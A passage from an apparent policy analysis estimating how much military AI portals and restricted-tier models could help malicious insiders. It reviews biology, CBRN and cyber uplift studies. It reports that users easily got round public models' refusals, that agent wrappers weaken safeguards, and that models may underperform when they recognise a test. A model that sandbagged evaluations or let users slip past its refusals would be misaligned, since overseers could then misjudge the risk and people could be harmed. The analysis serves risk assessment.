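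Models have, however, helped novices a great deal with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming problems from eight sets of biology tests, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better on their own.

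The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these two studies and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The RAND results fit this conclusion, which is one more reason to expect hacking skills to spread more easily than weapons-making skills.

### Why the comparison matters

Nearly all these trials compare a model with the internet alone, but GenAI.mil should be compared with the public version of the same model. If ChatGPT on the user's phone gives the same answer, the portal adds roughly nothing, even if the model produces the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues measured. The example therefore sets the portal's chance of uplift at only 2 percent.

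One small trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), did compare two models. Reflection asked novices to write a plan for a biological threat with help from either its own Beam model, before launch, or Kimi K3, an existing downloadable model. Participants did not know which model they had. Reflection concluded that neither offers material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, given the small number of participants and one unusual result. But the trial was designed to measure the right thing, which is what a new model adds to those already available.

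Three things could raise the uplift from the government's version: looser refusals, restricted data or tools, and access before the public.

**Refusals.** An Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a model's safeguards can change the result. In it, 527 people with little technical training wrote attack plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some used a pre-release model from the start, some used only the internet, and a third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

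The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically reliable, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met all three criteria. After Amazon gave the model further safety training and updated its filters, a repeat of the test found no material uplift in any area. Safeguards alone can therefore stop a model from providing material help, and loosening them could presumably restore that help. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' opinions of what might work.

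Other results suggest that refusals matter less than this. Half of the RAND participants with AI met at least one refusal, but the refusals mostly slowed them down. Almost 90 percent of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If people can get round a public model's refusals that easily, a military version without them adds more convenience than capability. The Department has not published its refusal rates, so this effect could be near zero or substantial.

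**Data and tools.** In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give names to improvements that come from outside the model. "Inference gain" comes from letting a model use more computing power for each answer. "Systems gain" comes from the tools and instructions around it, such as those that turn a chatbot into an agent. "Asset gain" comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as classified data, government expertise or special hardware. Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company supplies the Department.

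The first two gains are open to almost anyone. Google's Big Sleep, an example of systems gain, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw. Once people know how to build such a system, the method spreads freely, so it does not stay a government advantage for long. Inference gain may even be smaller on classified networks, where computing power is scarce, than for a paying customer outside. Tools can also weaken refusals. The biosecurity review describes agent systems that give help the model inside them would have restricted.

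Asset gain, by contrast, goes only to the holder of the asset. An ordinary model becomes far more useful to an attacker when it can search a government list of unpatched software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. They admit that the gain from secret assets is very hard to estimate, because the people who test models cannot see the assets.

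The paper discusses the main objection, that the underlying model still limits what tools and data can achieve. This is true, and Big Sleep relied on a model close to the frontier. But the limit provides little reassurance here, because the Department is supplying frontier models and the assets together.

**Time.** An unreleased model gives its users an advantage only until the public can get something as good. If AISI's doubling time holds, a model six months ahead of public models can handle cyber tasks about two and a half times as long as those they can handle. Suppose the restricted model in the example is ahead for three months, with a 50 percent chance of uplift, and that chance then falls to the portal's 2 percent for the rest of the year. The average chance over the year is 14 percent, and the expected harm falls from 1.25 to 0.35, which is still twice the portal's figure. If the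 supplier replaces the model with a newer unreleased one every few months, the average stays near 50 percent.

### Overstated or understated?

A sceptic can make a good case that GenAI.mil hardly matters. It gives a malicious insider a version of a product he could buy, with fewer features and his name attached to every prompt. Among millions of cleared people, two or three are known to betray their country each year, and the one soldier known to have planned an attack with a model used a public one. Sperisen and colleagues strengthen the argument, because if anyone can buy an agent that completes these attacks for less than $20, closing the portal would not remove that ability. The same tools also help people defend networks, a benefit that tests of attackers don't measure.

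The sceptic is probably right about the portal as it was in 2026, and 2 percent may be too high. The sceptic's argument depends on the public already having what the portal offers, so it does not apply to a model with secret data attached.

One reason the worry may be understated is that the trial participants are mostly novices, while the Department's users include people trained in explosives, intelligence and network attack. The novices in the biology laboratory struggled partly because they lacked practical skill, which a trained person already has. The biosecurity review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

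Some evidence from cyber work supports this. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day competition. The company found that AI helped experienced teams a good deal and weaker teams much less. It does not appear to have assigned teams at random, so those with AI may have been different to begin with. The result also runs counter to RAND's hint that novices gain most. Still, a restricted tier consists largely of experts, and nobody has published a proper trial of what an expert gains from a model with classified data.

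The tests may also understate what models can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares developers' findings across recent models, describes the evidence on biological uplift as "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". It warns that a model may perform below its real ability when it recognises that it is being tested. Severity is even harder to estimate from past cases, because one case can outweigh all the others. Most of the 67 offenders since 1990 are forgotten, though Manning and Snowden are still well known, and the theft of EternalBlue did more damage than hundreds of ordinary leaks could have done.

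The sceptic's argument will weaken if the Department carries out its plan to spread frontier models across its secret and top secret networks. The models there would have far more users than the 5,000 in the example, and those users would have data that no public model has. With 100,000 users, a 10 percent chance of uplift, and the other invented figures for the restricted model, the formula gives one harmful case in 20 years and about 30 times the expected harm of GenAI.mil.
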